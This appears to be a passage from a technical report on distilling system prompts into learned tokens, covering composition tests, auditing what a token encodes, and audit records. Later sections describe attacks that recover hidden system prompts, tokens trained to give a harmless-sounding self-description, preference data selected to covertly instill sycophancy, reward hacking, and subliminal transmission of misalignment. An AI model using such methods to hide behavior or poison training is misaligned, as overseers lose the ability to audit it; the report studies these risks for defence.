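The advantage over written instructions is mostly limited to the Qwen models. The table shows success on unseen triples. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen come from the paper's comparison across sizes, and the rest come from its comparison across models.

| Model | Written instructions | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.0% |
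| Qwen3 8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 33.8% | 33.9% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 32.5% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

Using tokens and text together works best on every model except the smallest Qwen, and on the larger Llama it scores almost 13 points higher than text alone. Combining them does not shorten the prompt, but tokens alone would hardly shorten it either, because each replaces an instruction of only a few words. The method is better understood as a way to make a few important instructions more reliable.

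Radevski and colleagues also trained a token for replying in JSON, a structured data format, and combined it with three other behaviors on Qwen3-14B. They had trained the composition token only on pairs. Tokens alone succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, written instructions 64.4 percent and both together 67.5 percent. The tokens' order variance was 60 points, compared with 14 for triples in the same test. The number of behaviors may not be the only cause of these results, because all these combinations include JSON. In Anand and Chattaraj's study, the JSON instruction conflicted with more of the other instructions than any other did. A test with a different fourth behavior would help separate the two explanations.

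### Soft prompts that share an input without a joining token

Zhang and colleagues had more success placing soft prompts side by side. They trained four soft prompts of 256 vectors each, and each one imitated a version of the same model specialized in mathematics, programming, science or following instructions. In half of the training examples, they put 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text before the soft prompt to train it to work when other text came first.

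Without a soft prompt, the model averaged 50.4 on four benchmarks, one for each specialty. It averaged 65.4 when each benchmark used only its own soft prompt, and 67.8 when every benchmark used all four. Reversing the order of the four prompts changed the average by only 0.1. In a separate comparison with a different training algorithm, the unrelated text raised the combined prompts' average from 64.5 to 66.6.

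Zhang and colleagues also tried training each new soft prompt with the earlier ones already in place, but the average was lower, at 65.2. The score for following instructions, the first specialty they added, fell from 66.7 to 52.7 when they added the second, even though the first soft prompt's vectors had not changed. Freezing old vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that the old behavior will survive.

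These results are compatible with the poor results for side-by-side tokens on Qwen3-8B because the tasks were different. Solving a mathematics problem depends mainly on the mathematics prompt, as long as the other three don't interfere. Radevski and colleagues required every token to shape the same reply. The shop could use Zhang and colleagues' approach for separate jobs, such as processing returns and recommending products, but their experiment is weak evidence that it would work for rules that must all hold in one message.

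### Two concepts in one sentence

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) uses learned tokens as new words, or neologisms, in ordinary sentences, so a user can combine them with "and" and "not" instead of a special composition token. The researchers trained neologisms for several concepts on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and tested five of them in combination: single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers.

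A score of 0 means the model behaves as usual, and 100 means it shows the concept as strongly as the training examples do. The table gives averages over the five concepts.

| Request | One training template | Several templates | Several templates and a limit on vector size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 75 | 96 | 105 |
| One concept, negated | 76 | 89 | 91 |
| Two concepts | 52 | 76 | 54 |
| Two concepts, one of them negated | 80 | 76 | 89 |

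With one template, every training example asked for the concept in the same words. The larger set had ten positive wordings and six negated ones. Some positive wordings joined the neologism to an ordinary adjective, such as a request for an answer that is both natural and flattering, but none joined two neologisms. The models with several templates generally also trained for ten times as many steps, so longer training may partly explain the improvement from 52 to 76.

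The limit on vector size is an extra loss term, 0.1 · max(‖e‖ − 1, 0), where ‖e‖ is the length of the neologism's embedding. It discourages the very long vectors that training otherwise tends to produce. The limit improved most of the scores but removed nearly all of the gain on two concepts, which fell back to 54. This drop is not visible in the overall average, which rose from 86 to 89. Long vectors may help a concept keep its effect when combined with another, though the experiment does not test this.

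In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three neologisms together, with examples of every combination. The neologisms stood for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. When a prompt asked only for numbers, 97 percent of replies had more of them. When it asked for all three concepts, 47 percent had more numbers, 39 percent were short, and 67 percent were more probable. So training on the combinations did not prevent the concepts from weakening each other. A prompt with five examples did much better on numbers (87 percent) and slightly better on length (40 percent), but much worse on probability (24 percent), which is hard to convey through a few examples.

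### What the negation scores measure

The scores for negation look better than those for combining two concepts, partly because of how Hewitt and colleagues calculate them. They score a negated concept by subtracting the concept's usual score from 100, so a model that ignores the neologism scores 100. For example, if a request for an answer that is *not* flattering produces no more flattery than usual, the concept scores 0 and the negation scores 100.

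A model with no neologism in its prompt would therefore have beaten all three results for a single negated concept. Asking for an answer without the concept scored 76, which means it produced, on average, about a quarter of the effect of the training examples. With several templates, the effect fell to about a tenth.

When a request includes one wanted and one unwanted concept, the score presumably averages the two. A model that ignores both neologisms would then score 50, as would one that ignores the "not" and shows both concepts fully. A model that follows the wanted concept and ignores the other would score 100. Scores of 76 to 89 are evidence that the model expressed the wanted concept, but they don't prove that it applied the negation.

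The training examples also give "not" a limited meaning. For the negated templates, Hewitt and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies, so the model's usual reply became the preferred one. This trains the model to respond to "not flattering" with its normal tone, rather than to be critical or flatter less than usual.

A stricter test would use something the model already does. Suppose the support assistant apologizes in 60 percent of its replies to complaints, and that adding "not" and a token for apologies reduces this to 15 percent (these numbers are invented). The effect of the negation is

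(60 − 15) / 60 = 75 percent

An assistant that ignored the token would score zero. The tester should also run the token without "not" to check that it raises the rate of apologies.

Avoiding negation is safer for the shop's prohibitions. The developer could train one token on the whole instruction never to reveal internal prices, using a teacher that follows it, rather than put "not" in front of a token for revealing them. If the model failed to apply the "not", or a software bug dropped it, the remaining token would cause the model to reveal the prices.

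### Compressing what is already compressed

Nesting can refer to three operations, each with its own risks. In the first, a system compresses a text into gist tokens, then compresses those tokens into fewer tokens. A company might want this when a conversation keeps growing after the first compression.

Radevski and colleagues credit two 2025 papers with this kind of hierarchical compression, but the experiments in both papers compress ordinary text only once, and both papers credit hierarchical compression to a 2023 paper by Chevalier and colleagues. The first, *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, by Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, inserts gist tokens at the end of each sentence to summarize it. The second is *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, by Petrov, Sandler and colleagues.

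Some systems come close to nesting by compressing a long text in segments. *UniGist* (2025) and *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) describe models that read the gist tokens of earlier segments while computing those of the next one. Information from the first segment can therefore reach later gist tokens indirectly, through earlier ones. But the earlier gist tokens stay in the cache, so the model can still read them directly.

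Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that true recompression would be difficult. They trained gist tokens on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which worked well for instructions of about 20 tokens. On longer texts, the model did noticeably worse with gist tokens than with the text itself, even when there were as many gist tokens as words and the model only had to copy the text. A second round of compression would have to at least copy the first round's contents, which the original method does badly.

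Averaging the activations of neighboring tokens, which requires no learned compressor, usually worked better. Petrov and colleagues then improved on both methods by spreading the gist tokens evenly through the text, letting each one read only nearby text, using separate weights for compression, and making each layer's summary available one layer earlier. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered incorrectly on DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

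| Method | Ratio 2:1 | Ratio 10:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original gist tokens | 60.6% | 57.2% |
| Averaging | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Improved gist tokens | 16.6% | 22.4% |

The model got 12.2 percent wrong with the full text and 65.6 percent wrong with no text. Even the improved method loses some information in one round of compression, and a second round could not recover it. A company that keeps its written prompts can avoid a second round by always compressing from the original text.

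### Distilling a model that is already distilled

The second kind of nesting happens in the weights, as when the shop distills its holiday instruction into a model that already contains the five rules. Snell and colleagues' sequential and recursive distillation are procedures for this. In their experiment with numbered tasks, the second round of distillation was meant only to overwrite the first, so they didn't measure how much of an old prompt survives when a developer wants to keep it.

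The loss could add up quickly. In the main test, one round recovered about 75 percent of the prompt's effect. If each further round kept 75 percent of what remained, 56 percent would be left after two rounds and 42 percent after three. The actual figures could be higher, since it may be easier to train a model to reproduce its own behavior than to absorb a new prompt. They could also be lower for a rule that is relevant to few training queries.

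In a related experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training a new soft prompt on top of the old ones damaged an existing ability. After each round, the shop should compare the results for the old rules with those of the original model under the full written prompt. If it compares each round only with the previous one, it could miss a series of small losses.

### When one instruction governs another

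In the third kind of nesting, one instruction determines whether another applies. For example, the operator's rule against revealing internal prices should hold even when a customer asks for them, and a user's request for a long answer should not override the 120-word limit. A joining token for "and" can't express this because it treats both instructions alike. Radevski and colleagues did not train a token for "unless" or "takes priority over".

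Their results also don't show whether a model would follow a token over a contrary request. They used a language model to separate each user's question from constraints such as a desired length, so the questions did not conflict with the tokens. A shop's customers will sometimes ask for the opposite of what a token requires, so the tester can add such requests to the usual queries and compare the token with the written rule on each.

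Castillo and colleagues' separate control channel is evidence that an operator's signal can still work when user text contradicts it, but their model was designed for that channel from pretraining. Dearnaley's nested tags could mark which passage an instruction applies to, but they are only a proposal.

In a text prompt, a developer can state which rule has priority. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, grouping related ones and adding a note on priority where two conflicted. For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 points on GPT-5-mini and 3.3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was essentially unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They didn't test the priority notes separately from the rest of the rewriting. The notes can't make contradictory instructions compatible, so a developer still has to decide which one to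 give up.

### Two pairs of rules from the shop's prompt

The rules to reply in the customer's language and to stay under 120 words are compatible and resemble the behaviors Radevski and colleagues combined. The shop could train a token for each and join them with a composition token. It should then run five conditions on the same messages: each token alone, both tokens in each order, and the two rules in writing. If the assistant follows the language rule 99 percent of the time and the word limit 97 percent, about 96 percent of replies should satisfy both. A much lower figure would mean the tokens interfere with each other.

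In the published tests, each language token stands for one fixed language, whereas the shop's rule depends on the message. This difference could matter because the same token has to produce different replies to a Portuguese complaint and a German one. The test therefore needs messages in many languages, including some not used to train the composition token.

The rule to refuse legal advice can conflict with the rule to hand angry customers to a human. Suppose a furious customer writes, "Your heater burned my carpet. Can I sue you?" A single reply can both refuse and hand the customer over, but refusing first may make the customer angrier, and a long explanation of the refusal delays the handover. The shop probably wants the assistant to hand the customer over at once without commenting on the legal question.

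Joining two separately trained tokens with "and" gives the model no information about this preference. The developer could write the priority into the teacher's prompt and train one token for both rules, using many messages that trigger both. The developer could also keep these two rules as text, including the sentence about priority, and use learned tokens only for language and length. Alternatively, the shop's software can detect an angry message and route it to a human before the model replies. The two rules then never compete, but the handover depends on how well the software detects anger.

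## Finding out what a learned token means

When a learned token replaces the support assistant's prompt, people can still read the text in the shop's file, but the model receives only a vector, which nobody can read. The vector can differ from the file in ways that reading the file won't reveal. Training may have lost a rule or added a habit from the training queries, or a developer may have changed the file and forgotten to retrain the token.

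Testing each rule catches losses only in behavior the tester thought to check. To find out what else a token does, a reviewer can try to recover the prompt from it, look up the words closest to it, or ask the model what the token means.

### Recovering the prompt from the token

Dong and colleagues train their token so that the model writes out the prompt when the reconstruction token follows the learned one. A reviewer who has both tokens can run them together and compare the output with the prompt file. If the output gives a word limit of 120 and the file gives 150, the token is out of date.

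A match identifies the text the token came from, but it doesn't show that the model obeys that text, as the poor results of memory tokens showed. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* reports that a single vector made an 8-billion-parameter Llama reproduce up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which no model could follow as instructions.

Some of a recovered text may be guesswork. On passages from books, the same model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens, but the vector accounted for only about 1,094 of the correct predictions. The model could predict the rest from the words before them. A stock phrase about being polite and helpful in a recovered prompt is therefore weak evidence that the original contained one. A reviewer should look for details the model could not have guessed, such as the 120-word limit.

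Failure to recover the prompt is just as hard to interpret. Tarasov and colleagues tested the same kind of vector on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which predicted 99.1 percent of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text at each step, but only 0.4 percent when it had to continue from its own output. The few errors were concentrated on the first two tokens, so everything after them continued from a wrong start. A reviewer who gets nonsense should supply the prompt's opening words and try again. Learned tokens like Shopify's, which nobody trained to reproduce text, may yield nothing readable even if they preserve every rule.

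### Why compression does not keep a prompt secret

A learned token that helps a reviewer recover the prompt also helps anyone who copies the token, so compression doesn't reliably hide the prompt from outsiders. *Memory Tokens* (2025) found that models with at least 8 billion parameters could rebuild a text from its memory token without changes to their weights.

Activations can reveal text too. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a prompt from a model's last-layer activations, given access to the model's weights. In a test on 100 prompts of ten tokens each, one version of the attack recovered 73 percent of the prompts exactly. The paper recommends treating these activations as no less sensitive than the text. The result doesn't directly apply to a cached system prompt, which is far longer and is stored as keys and values rather than last-layer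 activations. Still, a company that shares cached activations should not count on them to hide the prompt's wording.

An attacker may not need the vector or the activations. The method in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) recovers hidden prompts, including system messages, from the probabilities that a model gives to its next tokens over several steps. In one test, it raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17 to 60 percent. Distillation trains a token to produce the same probabilities as the written prompt, so a well-trained token probably leaks about as much as the prompt does. The shop's customers see only the replies, not the probabilities, which makes this attack harder. But if the assistant doesn't need the internal prices, the shop should delete them from the prompt before compressing it.

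### Looking up the nearest words

A learned token is a vector the same size as a word's embedding, so a reviewer can find the word whose embedding is closest to it. Doing this for each vector in a soft prompt gives a string of words.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that such a reading can be almost anything. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 and added a term to the loss that pulls each vector pₗ toward the embedding e(wₗ) of a word they had chosen:

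loss = task loss + γ · (1/L) Σₗ ‖pₗ − e(wₗ)‖²

Here L is the number of vectors, and γ, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull. The chosen words came from texts unrelated to the tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On most tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost completely, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percent on average. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another performed as well as an unconstrained soft prompt at rating movie reviews, although its nearest words were a line of code.

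Pulling the vectors toward a true description of the task lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percent, and so did pulling them toward an irrelevant text. The loss was smaller in larger models. On one task, accuracy fell by 1.2 percent with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2 percent with the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the embeddings. Each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors. Every layer of the model processes a vector after it enters, so small differences within a region can lead to very different behavior. They warn that a company could deceive its customers by selling a soft prompt that ranks résumés unfairly and citing its harmless nearest words as proof of what it does.

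Their models were small, but newer work gives no reason to put more trust in interpreting a token by its nearest words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) cites later findings that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from ordinary words, and that training them to be readable often makes them perform worse. A reviewer should not accept a token's nearest words as evidence of what it does.

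### Asking the model

The model itself can use the token, so it may also be able to describe it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with their neologisms.

Neologism learning adds one word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. For each concept, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new word. A stronger model wrote the preferred replies, following a written instruction such as to be as concise as possible. The rejected replies were the kind the original model normally gives.

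The loss is a variant of direct preference optimization. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, use the same loss. If r(y) is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply y,

r(y) = log p_trained(y | x) − log p_original(y | x)

then for a request x with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋,

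loss = −log σ( β · (r(y₊) − r(y₋)) ) − log σ( β · r(y₊) )

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the differences count. The first term widens the gap between the two replies. The second keeps the preferred reply from becoming less probable, which the first alone would allow as long as the rejected one fell further. With this loss, the tokens reproduced 92 percent of the intended change in behavior on average, compared with 70 percent when Hewitt and colleagues trained only on the preferred replies.

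They then asked the model what each new word meant, which they call self-verbalization. They requested synonyms and asked twelve longer questions, including what answers matching the word are like. They wrote the first words of the model's reply themselves to keep it from changing the subject. Training had included no descriptions of the new words, yet some of the answers were accurate. When asked about the wrong-answer token, for example, the model described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

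A model can also make up a plausible answer, so Hewitt and colleagues check descriptions with plug-in evaluation. They replace the token in the prompt with its description and measure whether the behavior stays the same. For the longer descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash first condenses the answers to the twelve questions into one instruction. They calculate the score the same way as the share of a prompt's effect recovered, but use the training replies in place of the full prompt.

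| Concept | Token | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions work almost as well as the tokens on average, but the one for the "like" token clearly fails. About 9 percent of the words in the model's replies were "like" with the token, compared with about 3 percent with the description. The description is mostly about a solitary, introspective and awkward tone, and mentions "like" only as one of several informal fillers. Even that mention may not come from the model's understanding of the token. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added it because the answers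 it condensed, those to the twelve questions, were themselves full of "like". A reviewer would have learned more from reading a few of the replies than from the model's explanation.

A high score can also mislead. The description of the wrong-answer token scored 127 percent, but it was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, while the training replies were factually wrong answers to the question. Both kinds of reply count as wrong, so the score was high even though the behavior was different. Plug-in evaluation therefore needs several measures, including some for behavior that isn't in the description.

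Another problem is that the model's synonyms seem to partly describe where a vector started rather than what training added. Hewitt and colleagues started the embeddings for "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers from the word "single". The model's synonyms for the "like" token were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and those for the flattery token included "unique" and "unrivaled". Shopify starts its vectors from the prompt's own embeddings, so a description of a token that compresses the prompt might resemble the prompt even if training had lost some of the rules. The reviewer can check by asking the same questions about the untrained vector.

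A token's starting word doesn't fully explain the synonyms a model gives for it. Park and colleagues started two tokens on Mistral 7B from the neutral word "general". For a token trained on answers suitable for schoolchildren, the model gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For a token trained on answers of under 50 words, it gave synonyms including "brief" and "succinct". These are sensible, but none gives the 50-word limit. A reviewer of the shop's assistant could get an equally sensible answer and still not know whether the limit was 120 words or 200. When Park and colleagues asked what answers for schoolchildren were like, the model sometimes also produced invented words such as "poornessily". They suspect that it would otherwise have written the new token itself, which Hewitt and colleagues had blocked.

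A faithful token may prevent the model from describing it. If the written prompt tells the assistant to keep its instructions secret and the training queries include questions about them, distillation trains the token to make the model refuse those questions. A dishonest developer could also train the token to make the model give a harmless-sounding description of it. A refusal or a reassuring answer is therefore little evidence of what other rules the token encodes.

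### Machine-only synonyms

Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the token for single-sentence answers. The reply included a false claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list of synonyms included "lack". They then asked ordinary questions without the token, adding "Give me a lack answer." after each one. The average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 percent of the way to the length of the training replies.

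The word also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained with the token, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a consistent effect on models but make no sense to people. The odd phrasing of the request is probably not the cause, since asking Gemma for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences.

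Sensible words can fail just as badly. For the token that produces long answers, Gemma's first synonym was "detailed". When asked for a detailed answer, Gemma wrote 733 words on average, compared with 778 when there was no request about length. A human reviewer would probably have approved "detailed" and rejected "lack", and would have been wrong both times. People have to test a description by putting it into the prompt and measuring what happens, rather than judging it by how reasonable it sounds.

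The written prompt is already the reviewer's best candidate for a description of a token that compresses it. Comparing the token with the full prompt, rule by rule, is a plug-in evaluation of that text. The model's own descriptions are more useful for finding behavior that the prompt doesn't mention. If the model describes the support token as making replies cheerful, the reviewer can test both the token and the full prompt for cheerfulness.

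### Tools that describe soft prompts

Other tools don't depend on the model's answers to direct questions. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced one called InSPEcT. It runs a soft prompt through the model and copies one layer's activations at the soft prompt's positions. A second prompt lists descriptions of several other tasks and ends with placeholders, which InSPEcT replaces with the copied activations. The model then continues the list with a description of the soft prompt's task. The better a soft prompt performed, the more accurate its description tended to be.

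InSPEcT can also reveal unintended habits. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset where certain words tend to occur with certain answers. They had the model generate a description of the features it used. The model tended to give the associated answer too often when one of these words appeared in the description, but showed no such bias on average when none did. For the shop, this kind of tool could reveal, for example, that the assistant had learned to treat every message with an exclamation mark as angry.

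The method is hard to use because most choices of layers give nonsense. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Kongsomjit and colleagues had to try 1,024 pairs of layers, which took about 25 minutes per task. They instead trained a copy of the same model to translate soft prompts into text. For training data, they made soft prompts for 539 language tasks and paired each one with the task's written instructions.

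In another plug-in evaluation, Kongsomjit and colleagues used the translations as prompts on 96 new tasks, choosing the best of ten translations for each. The translations reached 32 percent of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13 percent for InSPEcT. Both figures include what the model can do with a generic prompt. The original instructions did only somewhat better than the translations, so any description of a task probably leaves out much of what its soft prompt learns. The researchers say their translator identifies the task but not how the soft prompt solves it.

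The translator's mistakes are also hard to spot because a wrong translation can be fluent. For a soft prompt that rates movie reviews on a five-point scale, it produced an instruction to sort messages into invitations, calls to retweet and other information. Each translator works for only one base model, though training a translator takes just three days on a single GPU.

Compressed prompts might suit this approach better than the tasks in that experiment. A developer who has compressed many prompts has the exact text behind each vector, whereas Kongsomjit and colleagues had to use task instructions that the soft prompts had never been trained to match. A translator trained on these pairs of vectors and prompts might learn to list each prompt's rules. But it would also learn to list rules that the vector had lost, unless the developer first removed the rules that failed their tests from the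 training text.

### What an audit record should hold

None of these methods can reliably turn a vector back into rules, so the developer should keep a record linking the vector to the text and the tests. Each part of the record lets an auditor check something different.

| Part of the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt text and version number | Which rules the developer intended, and whether the text has changed since training |
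| Training queries | Whether any of them triggered the price rule or the other rarely used rules |
| Teacher outputs and sampling settings | Whether the prompted model followed the rules that the token had to copy |
| Exact version of the model and tokenizer | Whether the server runs the model on which the developer trained and tested the token |
| The vector, its starting values and the training settings | Whether the vector in use is the one in the record |
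| Test queries and results for each rule | Whether each rule survived, and how well the full prompt and the model without a prompt did on the same queries |

The record must include the vector itself, because a second training run can end at a very different one. An auditor therefore has to compare a retrained token with the old one by the behavior each produces, not by how close the two vectors are. The developer can store a checksum of the vector to confirm that the server uses the recorded one, and the model's weights need a checksum too. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

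The teacher outputs help locate the cause of a failure. Suppose the assistant gives a customer legal advice despite a written rule against it. If the teacher's replies also contain legal advice, the rule was too weak and needs rewriting. If the teacher always refused, compression lost the rule. If none of the queries asked for legal advice, the developer has to add queries that do before training again. Real customer messages may contain names and addresses, so the shop should remove these before storing the queries and replies.

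The record can also include a model's description of the token, with its plug-in score. The description should not replace the test results, and it must be labeled as the model's own account so that nobody later mistakes it for the developer's instructions.

### When the record goes out of date

The simplest case is an edit to the prompt. If the shop raises its word limit to 150, the prompt file and the token won't match until the developer trains a new token. With every reply, the server can log the version of the prompt that the token was trained from, so an auditor can look up the text.

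An update to the model is more serious, because a vector has its effect only through the weights of the model it was trained with. A text prompt usually still makes sense to a new model. The translations by Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, worked at least as well on GPT-4o mini as on the Llama model they came from. If the new version has embeddings of a different size, the old token won't load and somebody will notice. If the size is the same, the token loads without an error but may have a different effect. The serving software should therefore compare the model's checksum with the one in the record at startup and stop if they differ.

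After a model update, the developer has to collect new teacher outputs, train a new vector and repeat every test. A reconstruction token also has to be retrained. The old test results for the full prompt don't carry over either, because the new model may follow the same written rules better or worse.

The record goes out of date fastest when training changes the tokens and the weights together. Shopify describes this as a way to keep improving a model without distilling the prompt again each time. But the later rounds train on new data, not on replies from a model given the prompt. If that data contains many long answers, the assistant may start to exceed the 120-word limit that is still in the prompt file. After a few rounds, no written text describes what the developer trained the assistant to do.

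The developer should then treat the weights and the tokens as a single version and add each round's training data to the record. As with repeated distillation, the standard for the five rules is still the original model with the full written prompt. If the new data is meant to change a rule, somebody has to write the change into the prompt first, or the test will count the intended behavior as a failure.

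## Choosing between learned tokens and preference fine-tuning

An auditor can compare a learned token with the prompt it replaced. Preference fine-tuning leaves only people's comparisons and the changed weights. If somebody will have to check the assistant's behavior later, this is a good reason to write a prompt and compress it. But training may still teach the token things that aren't in the prompt. Some of what a shop wants from its assistant is also hard to write down.

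### Where the advantage comes from

Suppose the support assistant gives a customer legal advice. If the shop distilled its prompt into a learned token, the auditor can look up the rule in the prompt and compare the model's replies with the token, with the full prompt, and with no prompt. If the shop trained the model on its staff's choices between 5,000 pairs of replies, the auditor can look for pairs about legal questions. But there may be none, or the staff may have disagreed, and running the model would not show what the shop intended.

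Compression has four advantages for an auditor, and they come from two separate decisions.

| Advantage | Decision behind it |
|---|---|
| The shop has written down the behavior it wants | Train on a prompted teacher |
| The full prompt provides a reference for testing | Train on a prompted teacher |
| The base model stays unchanged | Store the behavior in input vectors |
| The developer can remove the behavior | Store the behavior in input vectors or an adapter |

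Developers can choose where to store a behavior separately from what to train it on. They can distill a prompt into the full weights, which changes the model but keeps the written prompt as a reference. They can also train input vectors on preferences, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their new words. Such a token is easy to remove, but if people chose the preferred replies, there is no prompt to compare it with.

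Reading the comparisons is a weaker check than it seems. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, built preference datasets with a hidden purpose, using a method called Logit-Linear Selection. It scores each pair of replies by how much a chosen prompt s increases a model's preference for y₊, the reply that the dataset marks as better, over y₋:

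w = [log p(y₊ | s, x) − log p(y₋ | s, x)] − [log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)]

If the two responses in a pair have log-probabilities of −40 and −41 without the prompt and −38 and −42 with it, w is 4 − 1 = 3. One prompt told the model to be extremely sycophantic, agreeing with users whatever they say. From 740,000 existing pairs, Hu and colleagues kept the 25,000 with the highest scores, adjusted for length, and changed no text. Direct preference optimization on these pairs made models more sycophantic, including models from other developers. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the prompt, so a reviewer could read all 25,000 without finding the cause.

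The shop's staff are unlikely to produce such a dataset by accident. The risk is greater when a developer downloads comparisons or buys them from a supplier.

### Finding a text for a goal that has no prompt

Sometimes a developer can measure a goal but doesn't know what instructions would achieve it. For example, the shop might want to resolve more complaints with a single reply. With reinforcement learning, the developer would reward the model for each resolved complaint and change its weights directly. If a complaint counts as resolved when the customer gives up, the model may learn to make customers give up, and a reviewer won't be able to see this by reading the weights.

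The alternative is to search for a text that raises the score, have people read it, and only then distill it. A language model could suggest changes to the text, and an automated search could keep the versions that score best. If the highest-scoring text tells the assistant to discourage further questions, a reviewer can reject it before training changes any weights. On-policy distillation can then train the model to act as though it had been given the approved text. Different tasks need different texts, so replacing much of a model's reinforcement learning this way would require repeating these steps many times.

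Some evidence suggests that such a search can compete with reinforcement learning. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, which improves a text using written feedback instead of a single score. Feedback Descent outperformed specialized reinforcement learning methods in areas including molecular design and prompt optimization. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Biddulph and Carroll that used text optimization to expose reward hacks, ways to score well without doing the task. These results are only about the search, and distillation can still lose rules or make the model apply them too widely.

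The search also has to produce a prompt people can read. Hu and colleagues tried several ways to find a system prompt that would make a Qwen model predict a given set of replies well. Methods that used gradients to pick individual words improved the predictions but returned strings such as "fungal NK Willow schoolTake intelligence". GPT-5.4-mini, which suggested prompts and saw their scores, wrote readable ones, but the Qwen model predicted the replies no better with them than with an empty prompt. A developer who searches on the score alone may therefore get a prompt that is no easier to audit than a vector.

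### What the written prompt leaves out

A distilled student also copies the prompted teacher's failures. If some of the teacher's replies exceed a 120-word limit, the developer can filter them out automatically before training. A program can't as easily check whether the teacher handled an angry customer well, so people have to judge those replies. Once they are doing that, the developer might as well train on their preferences.

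The prompt also leaves out what the shop takes for granted. For example, it doesn't tell the assistant not to mock a customer's spelling, because the model already avoids this. An auditor has no list of such habits to check, just as there is no list of the refusals that compression can weaken. Preference fine-tuning doesn't produce a list either, but staff can reject a mocking reply when they see one, even if nobody thought of the rule beforehand.

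The most serious objection is that even if the prompt is readable and the training replies are harmless, the student may have learned something else from them.

### Traits that no reader can find in the training data

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1 nano teacher a system prompt to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything but numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher showed no such change. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning and first reported it in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025.

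Harmful traits also pass from teacher to student this way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, which makes a model express harmful views on many other subjects. They had the teacher write number sequences, removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. About 10 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in control students. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8 percent of answers from a student trained on these solutions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for the controls.

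A student picked up the trait only if it came from the same base model as the teacher or from a closely matched one. The trait passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because they share an initialization, but not between other pairs of different models. Putting the number sequences in the model's prompt instead of training on them did not transfer the trait either.

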